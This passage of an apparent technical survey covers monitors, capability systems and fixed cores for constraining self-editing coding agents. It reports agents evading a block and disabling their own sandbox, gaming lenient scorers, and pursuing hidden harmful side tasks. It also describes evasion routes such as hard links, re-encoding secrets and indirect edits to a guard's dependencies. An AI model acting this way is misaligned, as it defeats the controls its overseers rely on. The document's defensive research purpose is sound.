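Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could block writes to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could block writes to its own directory, but some users had legitimate access to files in it. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Anthropic's growing list of protected paths needs the same kind of updating.

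Tymshare next added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its licence. Nobody had edited that code, but the licence changed what it could do, much as a change to `shared/` alters the guard.

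In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it would not need either file's name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. The fault disappears because the user can no longer point the compiler to a file without also supplying the right to use it.

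A coding agent's harness can be confused in the same way. Its file tool takes a path from the model and opens it with the user's rights, even if the model got that path from a hostile document.

Miller and colleagues note that a deputy program that uses capabilities can still go wrong if it holds several authorities and tries each one until something works. To avoid this, the program has to keep a record of what each authority is for.

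### Revocation and copying

Miller and colleagues describe a technique from 1974 for revoking a capability, which critics have long said is impossible. The owner creates a small intermediary that passes requests on to the real object, gives the borrower access to the intermediary, and keeps the means to switch it off. Once it is off, the borrower still holds the reference but cannot use it, and neither can anyone to whom the borrower has passed it.

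Boebert raised another objection in 1984. He imagined a program with low clearance storing a write capability in memory that a program with high clearance could read. The second program could then use that capability to leak secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can copy capabilities as ordinary data, which most capability systems prevent.

Language models make Boebert's objection relevant again because a model can repeat any text in its prompt elsewhere. A capability system for agents therefore needs references that don't work outside their intended use, even when copied.

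### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission, which covers what it may do to objects it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and sends copies of the text to Bob, Bob has the authority to read it but not the permission.

Miller (2006) gives a programming example in *Robust Composition* that also shows the difference, although he uses it to explain how objects can share data. Two objects share a hidden counter, which one can only raise and the other can only lower. A program that holds only the second object cannot call the first or reach the counter itself, but it can lower the count, which changes the number the first object returns next.

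A diagram can put limits on a program's authority. Draw an arrow from each program to every file it may write, and from each file to every program that reads or runs it. For a program *x*, let Perm(*x*) be the files it may write directly, Auth(*x*) everything it can actually affect, and Reach(*x*) everything at the end of some chain of arrows. Then

Perm(*x*) ⊆ Auth(*x*) ⊆ Reach(*x*)

Reach(*x*) can be larger than Auth(*x*) because a program along the chain may check or ignore what it reads. Miller and Shapiro call a limit of this kind "arrangement-only", since it takes no account of how programs behave. The program cannot affect an object outside Reach(*x*), but it may be able to affect one inside, and learning more requires studying the programs along the chain.

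In an indirect change, an agent has no permission to write to a protected program but has authority over what the program does. In the invented repository, the path rule on `guard/` reduces the agent's permissions but not its authority over the guard.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. A designer who minimises only permission can satisfy the first reading and still leave the agent in control of the guard.

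### Grants that expire with a subtask

Least authority also applies to when a program holds authority. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, in *The Structure of Authority* (2005), argue that a program should receive authority in the right amount and at the right time. Coding agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one step. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws this access when the step ends.

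PORTICO works from a written contract for each task, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end a grant, and what is always forbidden. When PORTICO approves a request, it issues a handle that is valid for a particular task, file, kind of access and period. The monitor checks each handle against its own records, so copying a handle's text does not extend its use. This answers Boebert's objection for the tools that PORTICO controls.

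In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and then has to carry it over into `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. An attempt to read some unrelated packaging notes fails because nothing in the contract allows it. The agent then requests the second file, which the contract lists as available on request, and receives handles to read and edit it. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes those handles from the tools it offers the model and rejects any attempt to reuse them. If *c* is the first turn after the grant ends and *V*ₜ is the set of capabilities usable at turn *t*, then a capability α from that grant must satisfy

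α ∉ *V*ₜ for every *t* ≥ *c*

The model cannot end or extend a grant by reporting that it has finished. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started or a person's approval.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, running each task five times. The tests included 17 scenarios that put tempting but forbidden resources within reach and 37 coding tasks that needed temporary access to extra files.

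| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden effect, first set | Tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of permissions | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without later grants | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with grants | 0% | 87% |

The same contract defined both what the monitor should block and what the scorer counted as a violation, so the zeros show that PORTICO enforces its contract, but not that the contract was right. The second column is more informative. It shows that strict initial limits made most of the tasks impossible and that temporary grants recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

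To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both finished the work in all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, while the other version allowed them all, a result that follows almost directly from the design. Further tests with a separate answer file, which the monitor never read, had the same result for changes to files and Git data and for network requests.

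Fourteen tasks in real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, provided less evidence about safety because every arrangement, even full access, completed all of them without a forbidden effect. In another 42 runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31, while the version without expiry completed all 42. Some of PORTICO's grants expired too early, and some models did not request new ones.

PORTICO covers only actions that pass through its tools, and it relies on a catalogue that correctly maps each tool call to its effects. Its trusted events can also depend on untrusted inputs. In the example contract, a passing test run is one of the events that can end the grant. The monitor runs the test itself, but the agent may edit the API test file, so an agent that left the test failing could keep its access until another closing event, such as the end of the phase.

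Commercial agents implement part of this approach. According to Vaughan, Codex users can restrict permissions for a session but cannot have them narrow automatically as subtasks finish. For cloud systems, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that agents hold no standing credentials and that a broker issue a short-lived credential for each approved change.

### Identifying programs by their content

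A monitor can also recognise a program by its content. Ona sells a tool called Veto that computes a hash of each program, a short fingerprint of its content, and has the kernel block forbidden programs before they run (Ona, 2026). Moving or renaming a program does not change its hash.

Ona reports that Claude Code, with no hostile prompt, evaded a name-based block on a program and then disabled its own sandbox to finish a task. If the account is accurate, the setup failed two of Anderson's requirements, since the block did not cover every route to the program and the agent could switch off the sandbox. Ona has a commercial interest in the result, but it also reports a failure of its own product, Veto. Veto correctly identified and stopped renamed and copied versions of the program, but its mediation was still incomplete because the agent found a way of loading the program that Veto did not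 check.

Hashes work better for listing which programs may run than for listing which may not. Changing a single byte of a program changes its hash, so the altered copy won't be on either list. It will therefore run if the list is of forbidden programs, and be blocked if the list is of permitted ones.

Even a complete list of approved programs does not determine what those programs will do. An agent that works on Python code needs the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same whether it runs a script that tidies a text file or one that shortens the guard's list of protected folders.

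### The right to edit a shared module

Suppose the developer of the invented repository adopts PORTICO and lets the agent edit only the location helper in `shared/`, until its tests pass. This permission is narrow, but the guard imports the helper, so the agent also gains authority over any decision that depends on what the helper returns. When the tests pass, the permission expires and the agent can no longer edit the helper, but the guard continues to run the code the agent wrote.

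Capabilities inside the program would limit the harm. If the repository used a capability-based programming language, the helper could use only the references it had received. Given only a path as plain text, it could not open files or contact the network, but it could still return the wrong location, and the guard would act on it.

Type enforcement can break the chain if the guard's domain cannot read any file the agent may write. The guard then needs its own copy of the helper, or someone has to approve each new version before the guard can load it. Neither labels nor PORTICO's handles record that the guard imports the helper, so the developer still has to find such dependencies. If the developer misses one, a path rule lets the guard silently run the agent's version, whereas type enforcement stops the guard from loading the file. Somebody soon notices that failure, provided that the harness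 does not act without its guard.

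## The case for judging a command by its observed effects

With path rules, labels and capabilities, a monitor allows or denies each access when a program requests it. But a coding agent often asks to run a command, and one command can start programs that open hundreds of files. Supporters of another design argue that the monitor should observe a command's effects instead of trying to predict them from its text. In this design, the monitor runs the command where its effects cannot yet reach the real machine, then commits or discards them based on what it observed.

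Some evidence for this view comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter contributed to the problem because it checked the text of a command but not what the command would do. Agents often missed the effects too. In 68 per cent of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People tend to report the worst incidents, so these figures are better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they happen.

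### Running a command in a disposable layer

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most complete version of the design. The team is mostly from Google DeepMind and Google. Its system runs each command in a component called Isolate, which works out what the command did. A separate monitor then applies the policy. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs.

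When the agent proposes a command, Tether does the following:

1. Isolate places a disposable layer over the machine's file system. The command sees the usual files, but its changes go into the layer and leave the originals alone, an arrangement known as copy-on-write.
2. Isolate traces the system calls of the command and the processes it starts, recording which files each process reads and writes.
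3. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
4. Isolate translates the trace into a short sequence of abstract actions, such as read, write, copy and upload.
5. The monitor checks these actions against the policy. If it allows them all, Tether commits the layer's changes to the real file system. If it refuses any, Tether throws the layer away.

Network requests cannot wait until the command finishes, because the command may need the reply. The monitor therefore decides on each request based on the actions so far, and the proxy forwards or drops it. Tether cannot recall a forwarded request, even if it later discards the command's file changes.

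Isolate uses only eleven abstract actions and assigns them conservatively. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Isolate assumes that data passed from the first to the second. The new text may be unrelated to the first file, but system calls don't show what a process does with data in memory.

### A lattice of labels

Tether keeps a label for every file and network address, and one for the agent's context, which is the information the model has taken in so far. The labels form a lattice, a structure that Denning applied to information flow in 1976. A lattice is a set with an ordering, written ⊑, in which any two members have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The least upper bound is called their join and written ⊔.

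For confidentiality, Tether's test policy uses four levels:

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret

The join of Public and Sensitive is Sensitive, so combined data gets the protection its most sensitive part needs. Integrity has two levels, Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, and mixing trusted with untrusted data gives an untrusted result. Each label is a pair with one level from each scale, and Tether joins the two parts separately.

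Let σ(*f*) be the label on the contents of file *f*, and *T* the label on the agent's context. The main rules are:

- When the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- When the agent writes to *f* from its context, σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*.
- When a command copies *f* to *g*, σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *l*, where *l* is the label for the location of the folder containing *g*.

Copying leaves *T* unchanged because the data moves between files without reaching the model. The rules also fill a gap in SELinux, where a file keeps its old label after a program writes new data into it. But Tether assigns its first labels by matching patterns against paths and addresses, so the scheme still begins with names, as Gruenbacher said of SELinux.

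### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's server inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The agent may send a file to an outside site only if σ(*file*) ⊑ Public. It proposes three commands:

| Command | Action that Isolate infers | Label on the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report to the site | Upload | Public | Allow |
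| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
| Send the report to the site again | Upload | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands have the same text, file and site, so a rule based only on the text or the path has to treat them alike. Tether can tell them apart because the copy changed the report's label.

Passing the inventory through temporary files doesn't remove the label, since each copy keeps it. Sistla and colleagues contrast this approach with Dogwood, an Amazon rule engine for agents, which searches a log of past events. Dogwood needs either a separate rule for each number of copies or a broad rule that also blocks harmless uploads.

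Tether's full policy for uploads depends on the agent's context as well as the file. The label on the context can rise but never fall, so if the agent reads the inventory itself, Tether will refuse all later uploads to outside sites, even of public files.

### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its ordinary work. The main results cover only runs in which every action took place in the foreground, Isolate could trace it, and Tether had a model of its meaning. For comparison, they tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added.

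| | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial runs | 199 | 145 |
| Benign runs | 218 | 1,372 |
| Attacks blocked by Tether | 100% | 100% |
| Attacks blocked by auto mode | 86.9% | 97.9% |
| Attacks blocked by auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 98.6% |
| Benign runs blocked by Tether | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Benign runs blocked by auto mode | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Benign runs blocked by auto mode with Tether's policy | 14.7% | 1.7% |

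Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, a kind of failure that observing effects should prevent. On LinuxArena, though, the classifier with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and interrupted fewer benign runs than Tether did.

Tether wrongly stopped 74 benign runs. In 50, the agent edited a protected system file although this was not part of the task, and in seven it contacted an undeclared host. A cautious user might want to hear about both. The other 17 stops were mostly due to a limit of tracing. A broad text search opens every file in its path, including secret ones, and Tether has to treat them as read by the agent.

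The perfect score on attacks needs some qualification because the team refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, although it did not use information about the harmful side tasks to configure the policy. The traces were also recorded, so the agent couldn't try something else after a refusal. In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get past the monitor in ten small tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which also cause problems for path rules.

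### What Tether leaves out and what it trusts

Sistla and colleagues report the runs outside Tether's scope as percentages, without counts. They classify 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs as requiring a judgement about content, such as when an agent makes a malicious change to code in a file it is allowed to edit. A further 36.3 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5 per cent of LinuxArena runs involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it cannot follow the data through them. The team also left out runs that it could not replay to the end or whose outside services it could not imitate.

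For the runs in scope, Tether's trusted computing base consists of:

- the operating system's kernel;
- the system-call tracer, the driver for the disposable layer and the network proxy;
- Isolate's translation of traces into actions;
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

The policy and the first labels also have to be correct, and the agent must not be able to change them. The team used Lean to prove seven properties of its 24-rule test policy. One is that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can change a protected system path unless the policy exempts it. These proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't show that Isolate infers those actions correctly. To check that, the team tested Isolate on randomly generated file operations, which Anderson would have considered weaker evidence.

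### Deferring the decision

Tether judges each command separately, but the evidence against a command may appear only several commands later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, Kairos, that can postpone its verdict. Kairos runs an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine and checks what crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls and scripts look the same there because both arrive as file operations or network requests.

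Kairos refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the destination, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers all other effects.

A deferred file change goes into a staging copy that only the agent sees. A deferred request waits at a proxy, and the agent receives a placeholder reply if it doesn't need the real one. Requests to fetch content need an immediate decision. The agent keeps working while effects are deferred. This is called speculative execution because the system may later discard the results. An "oracle", by default a separate language model, then examines the record and releases or refuses the deferred effects, but it cannot override a refusal by the policy.

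In one example, an agent setting up a repository follows an outside guide that tells it to install a Git hook. Many legitimate guides do the same, so Kairos defers the write. When the agent later commits code, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and the oracle discards the hook because of the attempt.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent, Kairos cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks, about the same as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues refused every effect that Kairos would have deferred, completion fell to 42.7 per cent. Much of the system's usefulness therefore comes from deferring these effects instead of refusing them. In another benchmark, where attackers adapted their text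 to the defence, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence.

These benchmarks use simulated tools, so an adapter fed their tool calls to Kairos in place of real file operations and requests. The results are good evidence for the policy and the oracle, but they don't show whether the boundary catches everything. The team measured that the real boundary added about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each request.

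Kairos also tracks the origin of data less thoroughly than Tether does. It compares values that leave the virtual machine with values that entered it, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. An agent can evade this check by deliberately re-encoding a secret, and Hempel and colleagues exclude that case from their claims about which effects Kairos will authorise.

### Staging file changes for the user

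YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues first described in April 2026, is a Linux file system that stages an agent's changes until the user commits them. By default it takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but it cannot commit its own work. Undoing changes can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS can also block an access while it asks the user. It covers only files, so it cannot hold back a network request.

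The team tested YoloFS on eleven tasks where an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive side effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the user could still reject them. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made anything unusual easier to spot.

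On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. With YoloFS, it had to involve the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. YoloFS reduces interruptions partly by moving the user's decision to the end, when the user can review a list of actual changes. But the three cases that Claude accepted show that an effect can be fully visible and still look like part of the task.

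### Checking declared tool calls instead

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks an action before it runs. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. It applies rules to this graph in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. The rules can follow influence through any number of steps, so FORGE can refuse an email to an outside recipient if both an untrusted document and a secret file contributed to it.

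A declared tool call often has a clearer meaning than a list of system calls. In one case study, FORGE stopped a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Such a rule would be difficult to apply with Kairos, because a scan looks like any other set of file operations at the boundary Kairos monitors. FORGE is also fast, with a median decision time below one millisecond in the customer-service tests.

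On AgentDojo, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent when the agent also received repeated reminders of the user's request. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Kairos, because the two teams used different models and attacks.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy if it intercepts every relevant action and records the relevant events correctly. The guarantee does not cover code that bypasses the tools and network libraries they instrumented. This limitation matters more for an agent that can rewrite its own tools.

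### What the soundness theorem proves

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a general theorem about monitors that allow or refuse each effect. Their "contract" *C* specifies the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, limits on resources, and where data may go. The monitor compares each proposed effect with the contract and with the effects it has already allowed. If *P* is any finite sequence of proposed effects and Run(*P*) is what the monitor lets through, then

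Run(*P*) satisfies *C*

The theorem guarantees that the effects that get through comply with the contract, whatever the agent attempts. This holds even if the model is hostile or has followed an attacker's instructions.

The proof considers one effect at a time. The record starts empty, so it contains no violation. If the monitor refuses an effect, the record stays the same. If it allows one, that effect complies with the contract given everything before it, so the longer record complies too. The Lean proof assistant has checked the argument.

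The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the monitor, so its practical value depends on whether its assumptions hold. Mediation requires that every real effect of the covered kinds reach the monitor before it happens, and that it not happen if the monitor refuses it. Code that bypasses FORGE's instrumentation violates this assumption. The software must also extract the right event from each effect, including any data flow that the contract restricts. The hard-link gap in early versions of Tether was a failure to do this.

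David and colleagues also consider systems that change while they are running. Their guarantee holds through a series of changes if each one preserves a safety condition, which in their worked model is that mediation stays on. For a self-editing agent, someone has to show that every edit that could affect the monitor preserves this condition.

Another limit of their model is that the event for a file write records the path and the type of access but not the new contents. A careful rewrite of a helper module and a sabotaged one therefore produce the same event.

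### When the effect comes after the commit

Suppose the agent in the invented repository works under Tether and rewrites the location helper in `shared/`, dropping an edge case. Isolate observes some reads and a change to one permitted file, the policy allows them, and Tether commits the result. The missing edge case has no effect until the guard calls the helper, possibly days later.

Defenders of this design can reply that changed code has no effect until it runs. If the agent's new planning code later tries to upload the inventory, Tether will trace that command too and block the upload. The monitor doesn't need to determine what the edit does, as long as everything built from it also runs under observation. This argument is strong for most of the code in `agent/`.

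Judging a command by its observed effects doesn't help with a process that runs outside the monitor. If an editor extension on the developer's own machine loads a file that the agent changed, Tether has no trace of what happens next. The method also works poorly for the guard, because the guard can make a wrong decision without making any unusual system call. If the guard wrongly approves a write, Tether will catch the mistake only if its own policy forbids that write.

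Kairos can wait longer, as the Git hook shows, but not indefinitely. It has to settle deferred effects by the end of the task, and the prototype has to settle them earlier if another effect needs to be held. If the agent had not committed any code in that time, the oracle would have had to judge the hook without seeing it run. The same problem arises with a helper that the harness loads at its next start-up. The monitor could test the changed code before the commit, but it would observe only the cases the test exercised. No monitor can determine in general what a program will do later.

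Kairos does protect against one kind of self-editing, in which an agent rewrites its installed harness inside the virtual machine. Kairos doesn't check changes to tools installed there, but every file change to the working directory and every network request must still pass the monitor. The protection ends when someone runs the modified code outside the virtual machine.

### What integrity labels can add

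An integrity label can keep a warning attached to a file after the commit. If the agent reads a web page that the policy classes as untrusted, Tether marks the agent's context Untrusted, along with anything the agent then writes from that context. The label stays with the file in later commands and passes to copies. A policy could use the label to keep the guard from loading the new helper, in line with Biba's integrity rule that trusted programs should not read less trusted data.

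Tether doesn't currently support this. None of its eleven actions represents running a file, and its read action doesn't record which program read the file. A policy therefore cannot let the agent read the untrusted helper while forbidding the guard to load it. The test policy also leaves ordinary source code largely unprotected, because it stops an untrusted context from writing to a trusted file only if the file is Sensitive, Secret or on a list of protected paths. The developer could add the helper to that list, but would again have to find the dependency first.

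The labels also describe where data came from, not whether it is correct. Tether treats the agent's context as trusted at the start, so a helper that the agent breaks by mistake can still be labeled Trusted. A developer could instead start the context as Untrusted, but then every file the agent wrote from it would also be Untrusted, and a guard that loaded only trusted code could never use an improved helper unless someone raised its label.

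Endorsement is security engineers' term for raising an integrity label. Tether has no action for it, although Sistla and colleagues say that one would be easy to add. In Kairos, the oracle performs endorsement each time it releases an effect that depends on untrusted data. To decide whether to release the effect, it has to read some of the material that may have misled the agent. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded against Kairos exploited this by targeting tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the user's.

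## The case for a fixed core outside the agent's reach

Under each of the previous designs, the developer of the invented repository still had to work out which files the guard depends on. Supporters of a fixed core would give the guard its own copy of all of them. They divide the system into a part that the agent may rewrite freely and a core that grants permissions, grades the agent's work and keeps the logs. The core runs from its own copy under an authority that the agent lacks, such as a separate user account or machine.

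Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, says the editable part should include anything the agent may legitimately want to change and exclude anything that would let it change its own grade. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, treat the amount of harness code that an agent may edit as a design choice, but insist that grading scripts and logs stay in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

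The main advantage of a fixed core is that nobody has to predict how an edit will affect the guard. If the agent drops an edge case from the location helper in `shared/`, its own tools may misbehave, but the guard keeps using the old version.

Running the monitor from a separate copy makes it hard to tamper with, and keeping it small makes it easier to verify. Neither ensures that the monitor is always invoked, which is Anderson's remaining requirement. For that, the agent must have no way to act except through the core. In *Airlock* (2026), the agent works in one virtual machine, while the policy engine and audit log run in another with its own operating-system kernel. The second machine also holds the user's credentials, so an agent that found another route to the network would still not have them. The drawback of this design is its large trusted computing base, which includes the hardware,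 the firmware and the entire second machine.

### Counting what the guard depends on

A small calculation shows how much a path rule on `guard/` leaves unprotected. Suppose the example repository now has three files in `guard/`, two settings files, and a build recipe with a lock file that records the exact version of each outside library. These numbers are invented, but ordinary software has many transitive dependencies, where one file relies on a second that relies on a third.

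For any file *f*, let *D*(*f*) be the files in the repository that *f* imports or reads, or that control how it is built. Let *C*₀ be the three guard files. Each round adds the dependencies of everything found so far:

*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ ⋃ { *D*(*f*) : *f* ∈ *C*ₖ }

| Round | Files added | Members so far | Writable by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Three guard files | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Two shared modules, one settings file, the build recipe | 7 | 4 |
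| 2 | Two more shared modules, the other settings file, the lock file | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | None | 11 | 8 |

The process stops when a round adds nothing, and the result is the dependency closure. Its eleven members are three guard files, four shared modules, two settings files, one recipe and one lock file. The rule on `guard/` covers only the three guard files, so the agent can still change the other eight. If *W* is what the agent may change and *M* is what determines the monitor's answers, these eight files make up *W* ∩ *M*, which should be empty. The files from the second round are especially easy to miss because nothing in `guard/` mentions them.

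The developer could extend the rule to all eleven files, but the agent needs the other eight for its work on `agent/`. Instead, the developer copies the eleven to a location that only a separate account can write to, then builds the guard and runs it there. If *M*′ is the set of copies, then

*W* ∩ *M*′ = ∅

The agent can still edit the eight originals, but the guard no longer reads them.

This holds only while the copy stays separate. If the guard still reads one settings file from the workspace at start-up, the overlap has one member. If a nightly job rebuilds the core from the repository's latest version, the overlap has all eight members again, though the agent's edits can take up to a day to reach the core.

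If the guard in the fixed core and the agent's file tool resolve paths with separate functions, the two may disagree after the agent rewrites its own. The guard could then approve one file while the tool opens another. To prevent this, either the core has to open the file itself or the operating system has to enforce the guard's decision at the time of access.

### What published systems keep fixed

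Ganesan ran the Infinity Machine in October 2026 on research problems whose answers a program can check. Its editable part contains prompts, tools, a playbook of lessons and the procedure the system uses to improve itself. Its fixed core contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive of earlier versions, the budget and the rules for accepting an edit.

Each agent works in a fresh sandbox. Ganesan never mounts the core's code, the scoring programs, the hidden data or any credentials in it, so the agent has no path to them under any name. This avoids the problems that links and duplicate names cause for path rules.

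The core also rejects any proposed edit that alters even one byte of a file the core owns or that touches more than twelve files. If the edit passes, the core grades the new version on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. A gain above 0.3 counts as an anomaly that a person has to review.

Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for one. The agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single iteration. In one task, the score rewarded a small neural network for having few parameters, and an agent reached a count of one by moving four parameters into the surrounding code as constants. Two of the verifiers, the programs that check answers, remained exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan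 fixed them. No agent had altered a verifier; these two were wrong from the start, and placing them in the core did not correct them.

In the system's autonomous mode, an agent also writes the verifier. The core tests the verifier on known cases, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final answer without seeing the verifier. In one of three such runs, the agent that wrote the verifier reversed the scoring scale, and none of the checks caught the mistake. A sorting network that beat the record would have scored 0.364, below the record's 0.455. No agent found such a network, so the mistake did no harm. But it shows that a core with intact code can still give wrong verdicts when an agent supplies one of its inputs.

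*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect a perfect gate. It treats the gate as a program that always reaches a decision about a proposed update. If the proposer can model the gate, it can construct an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The construction is artificial, but it is a reason to hide part of the grader from the agent, as Ganesan does.

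The experiment provides little evidence about self-editing. The core graded only one version that the system had written for itself, and rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run. All the research results came from the original version.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more generations. Its agents write mathematical proofs for Lean, the proof checker also used for Tether's monitor. An agent may rewrite its proof methods, its prompts, its tools and the procedure that produces its successors. A fixed runtime checks the proofs, scores the agents and manages the set of problems.

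The runtime ignores what an agent reports about its own success. It combines the agent's proof text with the original theorem and checks the result with a trusted copy of Lean. It also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or substitute a different theorem. The agent's code runs in separate worker processes on a copy of the workspace, so the trusted process never imports it. This prevents the agent's files from entering the core's dependency closure through imports.

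Over 15 generations, the share of problems the agent solved on a separate 244-problem test rose from 12.7 to 45.1 per cent. The result comes from a single run, but it shows that an agent can improve considerably while its grader stays fixed. Lean is an unusually favourable case because mathematics has an exact standard for a correct proof, and most software has no such standard.

Some researchers let the grader evolve too. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine checks each new grader against a fixed reference, but then includes its evolved grader in the panel that scores the system's proofs. With that grader removed, the evolved prover lost its apparent advantage and scored about the same as a human-designed version (4.03 versus 4.08).

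In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) describe SELF, a design for applications that rewrite parts of their own code at a user's request. They added it to Mailspring, an existing email program. A coding agent may edit most of the interface code and the related tests, but not the component that synchronises mail, the main process, the build and test infrastructure, or SELF itself. The core runs as a separate process and has no access to account credentials.

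SELF combines path rules with checks on content. The core inspects each write before applying it and refuses any outside the permitted folders. It also checks the imports in new code and rejects modules that start other programs or open network connections, along with any import whose module name is computed at run time. If a checking tool is missing or broken, validation fails, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

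Mailspring's existing code did not meet these standards, and the security checks reported 184 problems in it. The checker examines whole files, so agents that edited an affected file repeatedly got stuck, failing because of faults they had not introduced and were not allowed to fix. Dong and colleagues now record the existing problems before each change and count only new ones. This let the agents work, but the older faults remain in the program. Developers who add a core to other established applications should expect similar problems.

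The import checks limit what the agent's code can load, but they do not cover protected code that loads a file the agent has edited. Dong and colleagues mention that some changes require a full relaunch because the main process loads the changed code. The main process is protected, so it appears that the agent can change it indirectly. They describe their controls as defence in depth rather than complete isolation, and note that permitted code can still use Mailspring's own functions for network requests and account data.

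*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a similar boundary in a system that improves harnesses by exposing them to hostile instructions. Linux restricts which files and system calls the harness under test can use, and the harness must send every language model call through the trusted controller.

| System | What the agent may rewrite | What the core keeps | How they are separated |
|---|---|---|---|
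| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, playbook, improvement procedure | Scorers, hidden data, archive, budget, acceptance rules | The sandbox does not contain the core |
| Lean proof agents | Proof methods, prompts, tools, improvement procedure | Proof checking, scoring, problem set | Worker processes use a copy of the workspace |
| SELF in Mailspring | Interface code and related tests | Rules, validation, activation of new builds | Separate process, with checks on paths and imports |
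| *Evolution Under Fire* | The harness under test | Model access, scoring, stored state | Separate worker with operating-system restrictions |

### Why the chain reaches the build tools

The eleven-file closure stops at the edge of the repository, but the guard also depends on the tools that turn its source code into a running program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how Thompson altered a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. The altered compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both alterations when compiling it. Thompson could then restore the original source, and recompiling it would still produce the altered compiler, even though a reader would find nothing wrong in the code.

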